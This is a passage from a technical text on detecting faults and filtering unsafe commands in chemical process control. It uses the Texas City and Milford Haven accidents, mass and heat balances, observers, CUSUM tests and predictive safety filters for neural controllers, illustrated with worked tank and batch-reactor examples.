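The vapour cloud ignited at 1:20 p.m. The level transmitter sensed the buoyancy of a submerged body. Once liquid covers such a body completely, the reading depends on the liquid's density instead of its level. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the reading fell. The CSB found that the reading was likely false because the transmitter's calibration did not match the density of the hot liquid.

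The reading was believable because the operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but crews routinely filled the tower past it during start-ups. A second alarm failed to sound, which the operator took as confirmation that the level was falling. The sight glass was too dirty to read.

A rough mass balance would have exposed the error. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) gives the tower's volume as about 3,700 barrels, or roughly 74 barrels per metre of height. Feed came in at 20,000 barrels a day from 9:52 a.m., so about 1,170 barrels had entered by 11:16 a.m., enough to raise the level by 16 m. Adding the roughly 4 m of liquid already in the tower gives 20 m, the same as the CSB's figure.

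The operator did not have such good data. The outflow meter read about 4,100 barrels a day although the valve was shut, and the transmitter had shown a starting level of 2.7 m. But even a balance using both false values would have given a level of 15 m at 11:16 a.m. The apparent net inflow was enough to fill the transmitter's span in 10 minutes, so an alarm on the balance could have sounded about three hours before the explosion.

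The control system had no such alarm. The CSB found that the display did not calculate a material balance or show the flows in and out on the same screen, which made it harder for the operator to realise that liquid had to leave the tower.

A heat balance could also have checked the outflow meter. Hot liquid leaving the tower normally warmed the incoming feed in a heat exchanger. BP's investigators cite the lack of this heating as confirmation that no liquid was flowing out of the tower. Once the outflow started, the feed temperature rose from 52 °C to 127 °C in nine minutes.

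In the last minutes before the explosion, a mass balance alone would have made the danger seem to be receding. By 1:04 p.m. more liquid was leaving the tower than entering, so the mass inside was falling. But the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding and starting to boil.

### Milford Haven

A similar accident had happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes liquid hydrocarbons flowing continuously into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid escaped through the relief system, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour were released and exploded. The displays gave no overview of the process, and the operators had too many alarms to respond effectively.

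According to the CSB, the control system did not calculate a material balance, and the operators did not know how to calculate one themselves. HSE recommended that control systems display an overview of the process and, "as appropriate", material balance summaries. It also recommended an automatic device to prevent overfilling, such as one that shuts off the tower's feed. Unlike a balance on a screen, an automatic shutdown does not rely on somebody noticing it.

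People and faulty instruments caused both accidents, and neither plant used a neural controller. But a neural controller would have received the same false readings, which a balance would have helped detect.

A balance becomes less reliable over time because meter errors add up. If two meters each measure a flow of 833 barrels an hour with an error of up to 2%, the calculated contents can be wrong by 33 barrels after an hour and by 800 barrels after a day, which is more than a fifth of the Texas City tower's capacity. Engineers therefore need to correct the balance regularly with other measurements.

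### Data reconciliation

Data reconciliation adjusts a set of measurements until they satisfy the balances, changing the least accurate ones the most. Stanley (1993), in *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation*, describes it as a least-squares problem. If a feed splits into two products, the program chooses flows x₁, x₂ and x₃ to minimise

Σ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² / σᵢ², subject to x₁ = x₂ + x₃

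where zᵢ is a meter's reading and σᵢ the standard deviation of its error.

Suppose the feed meter reads 100 tonnes an hour and the product meters read 62 and 44, with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1. The products exceed the feed by 6. Reconciliation divides this imbalance among the meters in proportion to the squares of their standard deviations, which gives flows of 104, 61 and 43. The imbalance has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.4, so random error would produce an imbalance of 6 or more only about 1.4% of the time. A program can raise an alarm when an imbalance is this unlikely.

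The reconciled values can be less accurate than the readings if one meter has a large error. If the true flows were 100, 56 and 44, only the first product meter was wrong. Reconciliation corrects that meter by 1 of the 6 tonnes and moves the two accurate readings away from the truth. Because of this effect, which engineers call smearing, Stanley advised checking for outliers in the imbalances instead of in the reconciled values.

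The pattern of imbalances can also help locate a fault. In Stanley's example of several flow meters along a pipe, a meter that reads high disturbs the balances on both sides of it by equal and opposite amounts, while a leak disturbs only one balance. Stanley trained neural networks to recognise such patterns and concluded that balances remain valid outside the training data, where a network alone could not be trusted.

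Ordinary data reconciliation assumes a steady process. Stanley gives a typical averaging period of four hours to a day, which is too long for a batch reactor that finishes feeding in five hours.

### Observers and Kalman filters

An observer is an estimator for a changing process. It runs a model alongside the plant and repeats four steps:

1. It predicts the next state from its current estimate and the command.
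2. It calculates what the sensors should read in that state.
3. It subtracts this prediction from the actual reading to get the residual.
4. It moves the estimate by a fraction of the residual.

For example, if an observer predicts a tank level of 200 cm, the sensor reads 204 cm and the observer corrects its prediction by one quarter of the difference, the new estimate is 201 cm. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates this fraction from the expected errors. If the error variance is P for the prediction and R for the sensor, the fraction is P/(P + R), so P = 1 cm² and R = 3 cm² give one quarter. An observer can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, as long as they affect something a sensor does measure.

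### Why a wrong command leaves the residual near zero

An observer can detect many faults in sensors and equipment, but its residual does not show whether a command was right. For a linear plant, this follows from the equations. Let k count the time steps, and let the matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how the command affects it and how the sensors measure it. L is the matrix of correction fractions. Then

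Plant: x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), with readings y(k) = C x(k)

Observer: x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L[y(k) − C x̂(k)]

where x̂ is the estimate of x. The term B u(k) appears in both equations because the plant and the observer receive the same command. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels it. With e = x − x̂ as the estimation error, this leaves

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k)

The residual is y − C x̂ = C e, so it does not depend on the command either. Engineers choose L so that the error e shrinks toward zero, and the speed at which it shrinks is the same whether or not the command is safe.

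The tank that overflows at 400 cm illustrates this. Its level rises by 1 cm a minute for each percentage point the inlet valve is open above 40%. The level is 350 cm, the observer's estimate is 346 cm, and L is 0.5. The table compares two valve openings, each held for one minute.

| Valve opening | Actual level after 1 minute (cm) | Estimate (cm) | Residual (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (safe) | 345 | 343 | 2 |
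| 60% (wrong) | 370 | 368 | 2 |

The residual is the same in both cases, so the wrong command shows up only when a program compares the estimated level with a safety limit. At 368 cm, the valve is open wider than 58%, the highest safe opening calculated earlier.

The same limitation applies to nonlinear plants. If the estimate and the model are exact, the plant and the observer start from the same state, receive the same command and reach the same next state, so the residual is zero whatever the command.

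Equipment faults are different because they make the plant behave differently from the observer's model. If the controller commands a valve opening of 60% but the valve sticks at 40%, the tank's level stays constant while the observer predicts a rise of 20 cm a minute. The residual then settles at −20/0.5 = −40 cm.

A residual can also expose a controller's faulty model. In the earlier distillation example, the model had the wrong sign for the effect of reflux and predicted that purity would rise by 1, but it fell by 2. A program could detect this prediction error of 3, but only after the command had taken effect. The method does not work for a neural policy that makes no predictions.

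### Sensor faults that an observer absorbs

An observer corrects its estimate toward the sensor readings, so the estimate can also take on a sensor's error. If the tank's level sensor suddenly reads 20 cm too high, the residual jumps to 20 cm, then falls to 10, 5 and 2.5 cm over the next three minutes as the estimate approaches the faulty reading. If the error instead grows by d cm a minute, the residual settles at d/L cm.

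At Texas City, the level was rising by about 19 cm a minute while the reading hardly changed. An observer with accurate flow data, one update a minute and L = 0.5 would have had a steady residual of about −38 cm, large enough for an alarm. But its estimate would have been only 38 cm above the false reading, so at 11:16 a.m. the estimate would have been about 3 m when the actual level was 20 m. Engineers therefore have to use the residual to check the sensors before comparing the estimate with a safety limit.

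A smaller L makes slow sensor faults easier to see because the observer relies more on its model. With L = 0, the observer becomes a pure balance. A faulty level sensor then cannot affect its estimate, but flow errors build up without correction.

### Detecting small shifts

Even in a healthy plant, noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero. A simple test raises an alarm when the residual exceeds three standard deviations, but this can miss small persistent shifts. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formulas, which in slightly different notation are

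S⁺ₖ = max(0, S⁺ₖ₋₁ + zₖ − a)

S⁻ₖ = max(0, S⁻ₖ₋₁ − zₖ − a)

Here z is the residual in standard deviations and a is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a threshold h. With a = 0.5, residuals of 1, 1.2 and 0.8 raise S⁺ from 0 to 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5, although no single residual is unusual.

The best allowance is half the shift engineers want to detect, according to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*. A smaller allowance is better for detecting smaller shifts but slower for large ones. The threshold h sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The table gives the average number of samples before an alarm. JMP, a maker of statistics software, published the figures for the three-sigma limit and for h = 5, and those for h = 8 come from a standard approximation.

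| Shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM, h = 5 | CUSUM, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | about 9,600 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | about 740 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | about 84 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | about 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | about 4 |

With one sample a minute, the CUSUM with h = 5 would raise a false alarm about every 8 hours. Raising h to 8 would extend that interval to almost a week, but the test would take about 84 minutes instead of 38 to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. These figures assume independent samples. If successive residuals tend to be similar, false alarms will be more frequent.

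Very slow faults can still go undetected. If the tank's level sensor drifts by 0.1 cm a minute, an observer with L = 0.5 has a residual of only 0.2 cm. With noise of 2 cm, a CUSUM with h = 5 would take almost six hours on average to raise an alarm, and by then the sensor would be off by about 35 cm.

A CUSUM on the residual cannot detect a wrong command, whatever the values of a and h, because the command does not shift the residual. Engineers could instead apply the test to the estimated safety margin, which would help detect a controller that uses up the margin in small steps, but the test would also flag legitimate changes in operating conditions.

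### A heat balance for the batch reactor

The batch reactor described earlier needs an estimate of unreacted feed, because no instrument measures it. A heat balance can supply one. Each kmol of reactant B that reacts releases 150 MJ, so

n = (B added) − Q/150

where n is the unreacted B in kmol and Q is the heat released so far in MJ. Engineers can calculate Q from the heat that the cooling water has carried away, with corrections for losses to the surroundings and for the heat needed to warm the feed and the reactor's contents.

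After one hour of feeding, the pump has added 2 kmol of B, which could release 300 MJ. At 80 °C, the reaction has released about 170 MJ, which leaves 0.86 kmol of B unreacted. At 60 °C, it has released about 51.5 MJ, which leaves 1.66 kmol. The low heat release at 60 °C is a clear sign that feed is accumulating.

This warning comes from using the estimate of n in the reactor's safety condition, T + 15n ≤ 120. An observer's residual would not give it if the observer's model includes the effect of temperature on the reaction rate, because the model would then predict the slow reaction at 60 °C. After one hour at that temperature, the left side of the condition is about 85, so the batch could still survive a cooling failure. A program that stopped the feed when the estimate reached the limit, after about 3.9 hours, would prevent the hazard, and an earlier alarm on the trend would give operators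 time to investigate.

If the heat measurement Q is 5% too high, the estimate of n is too low, and the program stops the feed about 36 minutes late. An error of this size is easy to make. After one hour at 60 °C, the reaction releases about 27 kW, which would warm a cooling-water flow of 10 m³ an hour by only 2.3 °C. An error of 0.2 °C in the difference between the inlet and outlet thermometers would make the heat measurement wrong by almost 9%. Engineers can allow for this with a stricter limit, but it would also stop some safe batches.

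### Early warning of a runaway reaction

Other methods look for the beginning of a runaway in the temperature record, without estimating how much feed is left. Hub and Jones proposed a well-known criterion in 1986. It raises an alarm when the reactor's temperature is rising at an increasing rate and the gap between the reactor and its cooling jacket is widening. In symbols,

d²T/dt² > 0 and d(T − T_j)/dt > 0

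where T_j is the jacket temperature. The criterion needs no reaction model, and it can respond long before the temperature reaches a fixed alarm limit.

In the cold batch, the criterion would give no warning while the cooling worked, because the temperature would stay at 60 °C. If the cooling failed at the end of feeding, the temperature would start to accelerate at once, but the fixed alarm at 90 °C would take 31 minutes to sound. The criterion could therefore give operators up to half an hour more for emergency cooling or for adding a chemical that stops the reaction.

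The criterion does not initially indicate how serious the event will be. The safe batch at 80 °C would at first warm by 30 °C an hour, compared with 26 °C for the cold one, and its warming would also briefly accelerate. Both batches could trigger the alarm, although only the cold one would become hot enough to decompose.

Noise is a further difficulty. At the start of the runaway, the cold batch's rate of warming increases by only about 0.013 °C per minute each minute. If the thermometer has random errors of 0.1 °C, an estimate of this increase from three successive one-minute readings has an error almost 19 times as large as the increase itself. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but uses up some of the time gained.

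Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues developed another criterion, based on divergence. Divergence measures whether nearby states of the reactor move apart or together. If a small difference in temperature grows quickly, the divergence is positive and the reactor may be running away. For the invented reactor after feeding ends, it is

k(15n·E/RT² − 1) − c

where k is now the reaction's rate constant, E the activation energy, R the gas constant and T the temperature in kelvin. The term c describes how strongly the jacket pulls the temperature back. At the end of feeding, the divergence is 1.8 − c per hour for the cold batch and 0.3 − c for the normal one.

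This measure distinguishes the batches better than the initial rate of warming because it includes the unreacted feed. If c is between 0.3 and 1.8, it flags only the cold batch, even before the cooling fails. If c is larger, both values are negative while the cooling works, so the measure misses the hazard. An engineer could set c to zero to represent a loss of cooling, but both values would then be positive, so the alarm would need a higher threshold.

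### Detection rates on a simulated chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant used in Blakely's tests, is the usual benchmark for fault detection. Its standard data set has 52 variables, made up of 41 process measurements and 11 commands to valves and other equipment. It includes 21 faults, each of which begins after eight hours of normal operation in the test data. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) groups them into sudden changes, random variations, a slow change in reaction kinetics, sticking valves and faults of unidentified type.

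Most published detectors learn normal behaviour from data instead of using mass and energy balances. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) attributes this choice to a lack of prior information about the process's mathematical model. The published results therefore provide more evidence about statistical residuals than about the balances described above.

*Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the two usual measures. The fault detection rate is the percentage of faulty samples that a method flags, and the false alarm rate is the percentage of normal samples that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a program that flagged 5% of all samples at random would detect 5% of the samples from any fault.

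Faults 3, 9 and 15 are the hardest to detect. The first two affect the temperature of a feed stream, and the third is a sticking valve. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports that most studies leave these three out because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. They are probably hard to detect because the plant's control loops compensate for them, so the measurements barely change. A fault that the controls fully compensate for may do little harm, but it may also leave them less able to handle the next disturbance.

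The same paper tested a graph neural network, which learns relationships between variables, on 20 faults, including these three. The paper measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average was about 0.77, but fault 15 scored only 0.519, hardly better than chance.

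*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, published in February 2026, gives more encouraging results. Its method learns which variables influence one another and tries to reconstruct the readings from these relationships. The paper reports that it detects difficult faults, including faults 9 and 15, better than competing methods. But a method that outperforms a weak competitor may still detect faults too poorly to serve as a safety alarm.

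*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) made the problem harder by running ten copies of the process and putting a weak fault into only one. PCA, the classical method described earlier, detected none of the three faults tested (3, 4 and 9). A method that fits a curved surface to the normal data did best on faults 3 and 4 at the largest size tested. However, the methods raised a false alarm about once every 20 fault-free samples, which is far too often for a control room.

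These studies do not establish a best method. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* notes that published studies differ in how they divide the data, which faults they include, whether they score single samples or longer periods, and which measure they report. The disagreement over fault 15 could come from any of these differences. Recent methods have made some difficult faults easier to detect, but engineers cannot yet assume that a detector will find all three.

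The benchmark also provides little evidence about wrong commands from a neural controller. Its faults are disturbances, process changes and equipment failures, which residuals are good at detecting. A high detection rate on these faults would not show that a method could recognise a wrong command sent to a healthy plant.

### When the model is wrong

A balance or observer can raise false alarms or miss faults if its model does not match the plant. In the tank, for example, each point of valve opening might raise the level by 1.1 cm a minute, while the model uses 1 cm. With the valve at 60%, the level rises by 22 cm a minute, but the observer predicts 20 cm. The difference of 2 cm a minute produces a steady residual of 2/L.

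This is 4 cm for L = 0.5 and 40 cm for L = 0.05. The smaller L would make a drifting sensor easier to detect, but it also makes the observer ten times as sensitive to this model error. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, but faults smaller than the threshold then become harder to find.

The residual now depends on the command, but it does not distinguish wrong commands from right ones. Opening the valve to 60% is safe at a level of 200 cm and unsafe at 350 cm, but it produces the same residual at both. An alarm based on this residual would mostly detect large valve movements.

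Changing products can cause similar problems. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process to measure a "blind spot" in monitoring plants that make several products. Two of the process's operating modes make products G and H in ratios of 50:50 and 90:10, with different typical flows, pressures and temperatures. A detector trained on both modes may accept values that are normal in one mode while the plant is running in the other. A detector trained on only one mode would raise false alarms whenever the plant switched to the other.

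### When the check and the controller share a sensor

A check may fail together with the controller if both depend on the same instrument. Suppose the batch reactor's feed meter reads 10% low. The feed controller holds the reading at 2 kmol an hour, so the actual feed is 2.22 kmol an hour. After 5 hours at 60 °C, the reactor contains 4.9 kmol of unreacted B, and a cooling failure could let the reactor reach 133 °C.

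The heat balance uses the same meter, so it counts 10 kmol of added B instead of 11.1. It gives 3.8 kmol of unreacted B and a maximum temperature of 117 °C, just inside the limit of 120 °C. The faulty meter has made the batch more dangerous and kept the check from detecting the danger. A more accurate reaction model would not fix the estimate, because the error is in the amount of feed.

A scale under the feed tank would reveal the problem by showing that 11.1 kmol had left. The scale should have its own signal path and power supply, so that a single failure could not affect both instruments. Texas City had several level instruments, but the CSB found that none of those indicating the tower's level was working properly. Extra instruments provide independent evidence only if the plant maintains and tests them.

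## Testing each command on a process model before it acts

A safety filter sits between the neural controller and the plant. It tests each proposed command by predicting how the plant would respond, and changes the commands that fail. A second instrument can expose a faulty sensor, but it cannot show whether a command is right, because that requires a prediction.

### The predictive safety filter

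Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a filter that searches for a backup plan for each command. The plan is a series of later commands that would bring the process to a known safe region without breaking a limit on the way. If a plan exists, the filter passes the command unchanged. If not, it sends the nearest command that has one.

In the tank that overflows at 400 cm, the level is 350 cm, the inlet valve is 55% open, and the controller sends a command to open it to 60%. The natural backup plan is to close the valve by 5 points a minute until it reaches 40%, where the level stops rising. If the valve first opened to 60%, the level would still reach about 408 cm under this plan. The filter therefore sends 58.2% instead, which keeps the peak just below 400 cm.

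In general, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise (u₀ − u_c)²

subject to

x₀ = the current state

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0, for i = 0, …, N − 1

x_N ∈ S_f

Here u_c is the controller's command, f is the process model, N is the length of the plan, and g ≤ 0 stands for all the limits on states and commands. S_f is the terminal safe set, a region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the tank, it contains the states with the valve at 40% and the level no higher than 400 cm. The filter sends only u₀, and the remaining commands form the backup plan.

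If the model is exact, a filter that finds one plan will always find another at the next step, whatever command the network outputs. After the plant receives u₀, it is in exactly the predicted state x₁. The rest of the old plan, u₁ to u_{N−1}, still leads to S_f within the limits, and the simple controller can add one more command that keeps the plant there. If the filter cannot find a new full-length plan, Wabersich and Zeilinger's version shortens the plan by one step at a time until the process reaches the safe set.

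The problem resembles MPC, but the filter has no goal except safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that this generally makes a filter easier to design than a good controller. They also note that a filter can check a person's commands as well as a program's. It could also check setpoints from a language model, because it uses only the proposed value. If they came once an hour, there would be time to test each one on a detailed simulator.

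A simpler version needs no optimisation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes model predictive shielding, which simulates the proposed command followed by a fixed backup policy. If the simulated plant breaks a limit, the shield sends the backup policy's command to the real plant instead. In the tank example, a shield would close the valve to 50% rather than trim the command to 58.2%.

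### How a filter would treat the cold batch

In the batch reactor described earlier, the network lowers the temperature setpoint to 60 °C. So much unreacted feed builds up that a cooling failure could heat the batch past 120 °C, where the product decomposes.

A filter whose model contains only the temperature and the cooling load would pass this command, since the temperature stays in range and the load falls. To reject it, the filter needs both the unreacted feed n in its model and the limit T + 15n ≤ 120, which accounts for a possible cooling failure. Adding n alone would not be enough, because the plan breaks no temperature limit as long as the cooling works.

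Even with that limit, the result depends on how far ahead the filter predicts and what it can change. The table assumes an exact model, a network that always sends 60 °C, and setpoint changes of at most 15 K an hour.

| Filter | Action | Highest temperature after a cooling failure (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on unreacted feed | Passes 60 °C throughout | 126 |
| Limit; changes only the temperature; predicts 30 minutes ahead, with no terminal safe set | Passes 60 °C for 3.8 hours, then cools the batch to 55 °C | 129 |
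| Limit; changes only the temperature; predicts to the end of feeding | Passes 60 °C for 2.8 hours, then warms the batch | 120 |
| Limit; can also slow or stop the feed | Passes 60 °C throughout, but slows the feed after 3.9 hours | 120 |

The second filter makes the batch more dangerous than no filter. Cooling lowers T immediately, but most of the extra unreacted feed builds up after the 30 minutes that the filter predicts. Cooling therefore satisfies the limit for a while, but soon after the batch reaches 55 °C, no permitted temperature satisfies it, and almost an hour of feeding remains. A terminal safe set would rule out this plan, because a batch at 55 °C with the feed running does not stay safe.

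The third filter has to act early because warming the batch initially increases T + 15n. Its model must also include the cooling jacket's capacity, because by the time the batch reached 72 °C, the reaction would be releasing heat at about 140 kW, compared with at most 83 kW in a normal batch.

The fourth filter has the simplest method to return to safety, which is to stop the feed. With the feed off and the setpoint held, n falls while the cooling works. If the cooling fails, each kmol that reacts raises T by 15 K, so T + 15n stays the same. At 60 °C with 4 kmol unreacted, the reaction uses up 1.56 kmol an hour, so the filter can slow the feed to that rate instead of stopping it. Feeding then takes about 19 minutes longer.

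### Safe regions computed in advance

Other filters do most of the calculation before the plant starts. One kind uses a control-invariant set, a region in which every state has some permitted command that keeps the process inside. The set R of recoverable states, defined earlier, is the largest such region within the safe operating limits. For the tank, the formula for the highest safe valve opening at each level gives the edge of R.

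For other processes, a computer can find the region by reachability analysis, working backwards from the states that break a limit. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the result usually closely approximates the largest safe region, and checking a command against it is fast. But the method calculates a value at every point on a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 values for each variable, a process with two variables needs 2,500 points, and one with nine needs about 2 × 10¹⁵.

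Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, applied the idea to a simulated chemical reactor. During offline training, they used the control invariant set to design the reward, choose starting states and decide when to reset the simulation. During operation, their program retrained the policy whenever the state was outside the set, and a backup table derived from the set ensured stability. They report that the policy needed far fewer samples to learn. Bo (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, reports that a later version also kept the reactor stable when the simulation included uncertainty.

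A control barrier function describes a safe region with a formula instead of a grid. The function b(x) is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside. In a simple form, the filter accepts a command only if

b(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) · b(xₜ)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, one command can use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin.

The difficulty is finding a suitable b. For the tank, the obvious choice is the distance to the rim, b = 400 − h, where h is the level in cm. At 350 cm the margin is 50 cm, so with γ = 0.2 the level may rise by at most 10 cm in the next minute. But with the valve at 55%, the level will rise by 12.5 cm even if the valve closes at full speed. No command passes, although the tank is still recoverable. A valid function has to subtract the rise that occurs while the valve closes:

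b = 400 − h − e²/10

where e is the number of points by which the opening exceeds 40%. The margin is now 27.5 cm, and the filter allows an opening of up to 52.0%. With γ = 1 it would allow 58.2%, the same as the predictive filter. A smaller γ slows the approach to the limit, which gives operators more time to notice a controller that is using up the margin in small steps.

For nonlinear processes, a barrier function that is easy to find may cover only a small part of the safe region. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) explains how prediction can enlarge this part. If a backup controller can bring the process into the original part without breaking a limit, the starting state is safe too.

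Process engineers use a related method based on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the desired operating point and positive elsewhere, and a suitable controller makes it fall over time. If the region V ≤ ρ lies within the safe operating limits, such a controller can keep the plant inside it, and ρ − V can serve as a barrier function. Lyapunov-based economic MPC seeks the most profitable operation while keeping the process in such a region.

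*Cyberattack Detection and Handling for Neural Network-Approximated Economic Model Predictive Control* (Abou Halloun and Durand, 2024) gives conditions under which a neural network that imitates an economic model predictive controller inherits its protection. The process then stays safe for one sampling period after an attack, which leaves little time to respond. The paper also discusses reachable sets, which contain all the states the plant could reach. Engineers can calculate these sets for any command, whatever controller produced it.

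### Testing a network's whole plan

A network that imitates MPC usually outputs one command at a time. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) instead trains networks to output the full series of commands. A program can then test the series by simulating it once, without solving an optimisation problem. It accepts the series if it meets every limit, ends in the terminal safe set and has an MPC objective value no higher than that of a stored plan. Otherwise the plant follows the stored plan, made up of the rest of the last accepted series and one command from a simple controller. By the earlier argument about old plans, the process stays safe however inaccurate the network is, provided the model is exact.

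One test used a simulated stirred-tank reactor with two states and one command. The network alone kept the reactor within its limits in 99.9% of runs, and the filtered network did so in all of them. The filter helped more with a simulated quadcopter with ten states, where the network alone was safe in only 84.8% of runs. Evaluating the reactor's network and testing its plan took 0.083 milliseconds, compared with about 430 milliseconds for a numerical optimiser.

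The program used the stored plan 48.8% of the time in the reactor. In these cases, the network's plan had a higher cost 99.9% of the time and broke a limit on the state only 0.2% of the time. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how often the network's plans are dangerous, and plants that record interventions should also record the reason for each one.

Clement, Farsang and colleagues explain why the cost test rejects so many plans in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026). Near the target, both costs approach zero, so tiny differences determine whether a plan passes. They added a small tolerance, which shrinks as the process approaches its target. On a simulated robot arm, this raised the share of accepted plans from 4.4% to 97.1%.

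The method was tested on the arm, a quadcopter, a vehicle and a chain of masses. The networks broke limits in 0.6 to 7.0% of runs without the filter and in none with it. Much of this improvement comes from the stored plan, since a controller that only followed a starting plan from MPC also finished every run. For that controller, the objective that MPC minimizes was on average at most 1.6% higher than under full MPC. In all these tests, the simulated plant was identical to the filter's model, so the results do not show how the method handles model error.

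Another approach is to prove in advance that the network is accurate enough. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the network's error as a disturbance and gives a limit on that error below which the controller remains stable and always has a valid plan. The limit is proportional to 1/L^(N−1), where N is the number of steps in the plan and L measures how much one step of the process can magnify a small difference in its state. If L is 1.2, the limit for a 20-step plan is about one-sixth of the limit for a 10-step plan. Hose and colleagues warn that limits of this type are usually too strict to meet in practice.

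### Filters that learn from data

A first-principles model takes time to build, and many plants do not have one. Some researchers therefore train the filter too. Durkin and colleagues did this for the simulated polymerisation reactor described earlier. They trained a second network to predict a cost c from the reactor's state s and the controller's action a, then adjusted each action in the direction that lowered the predicted cost:

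a_new = a − η · ∂c/∂a

where η sets the size of the correction. They built the network so that c is convex in a, meaning that its curve has no separate dips in which the correction could get stuck.

The training data came from 100 simulated 100-hour runs per task, under simple controllers with randomly chosen settings. The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is the worst of these runs and 100 the best. One policy copied the recorded actions, and the other used reinforcement learning.

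| Controller | Start-up | Change to lower grade | Change to higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Copying, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction helped the weak policy a lot and the strong one very little. During start-up, it slightly lowered the strong policy's average but raised the worst run from 72.7 to 81.1.

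Durkin and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to predict the cost. It fitted the data better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.73 for the convex network. But the two networks often recommended opposite changes to the coolant temperature, and the convex one gave better control. This is the problem Turner and Guiver described, in which a model fits the data well but has the wrong slope.

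The method improves control, but it is not a safety test like the ones above. Its cost function measures how far the temperature and polymer concentration are from their setpoints, so it contains no runaway limit. The method also has no backup plan, and the corrected copying policy fed initiator more aggressively. Durkin and colleagues report that the temperature stayed within safe bounds, and they suggest adding limits on pressure, flow and temperature to the cost function. The cost network would still lack the same information as the policy, because both learn from the same records and neither receives the initiator concentration.

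Two papers from 2026 try to make learned filters more trustworthy. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from the predictive filter for a linear process, which can take the form

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + b ≥ 0

where y is the list of planned commands. Normally, H and b come from the process model. Yin and colleagues learn them by reinforcement learning, with penalties for broken limits and for changing commands. They report better safety, fewer unnecessary changes and less computation than with a conventional predictive filter.

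They also provide a mathematical test that can prove the finished filter safe for every starting state in a chosen region and every proposed command. But the test uses a linear model of the process to predict the next state, so the proof is only as good as that model. It also assumes that the filter solves its problem completely, whereas the fast version stops after about ten rounds of calculation.

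Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter inside a learned process model. Disagreement among the model's several networks indicates that the data are too sparse to trust a prediction. The filter avoids these uncertain regions as well as known failures, and becomes less restrictive as more data arrive. On two simulated benchmarks, a cart balancing a pole and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods.

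Disagreement among the networks does not reveal an error they all share. Every network trained on the distillation records described earlier would wrongly learn that purity falls as reflux rises. If the neural controller then cut the reflux to raise purity, the learned filter would predict an improvement and pass the command. A first-principles model would predict a fall in purity, because its equations describe the effect of reflux independently of how operators used it.

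### Model error and safety margins

First-principles models can be wrong too, and a predictive filter leaves no margin for their errors. In the tank, the filter allowed 58.2% because the predicted peak was just below the rim. If each point of valve opening raises the level by 1.1 cm a minute instead of 1 cm, the level will peak at about 405 cm. The valve is already closing at full speed, so new measurements do not help. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.

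The usual remedy is to plan against stricter limits. If the tank's filter requires a predicted peak of at most 395 cm, it allows only 57.0%, and the actual level stays just below the rim. The margin has to grow along the plan because errors build up. The method in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* starts with no margin for the current state and increases it at each predicted step:

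εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε · ρ^(i/2), with ε₀ = 0

where εᵢ is the fraction by which the filter tightens each limit i steps ahead, ε sets the size of the margin, and ρ is closer to 1 when feedback corrects deviations more slowly.

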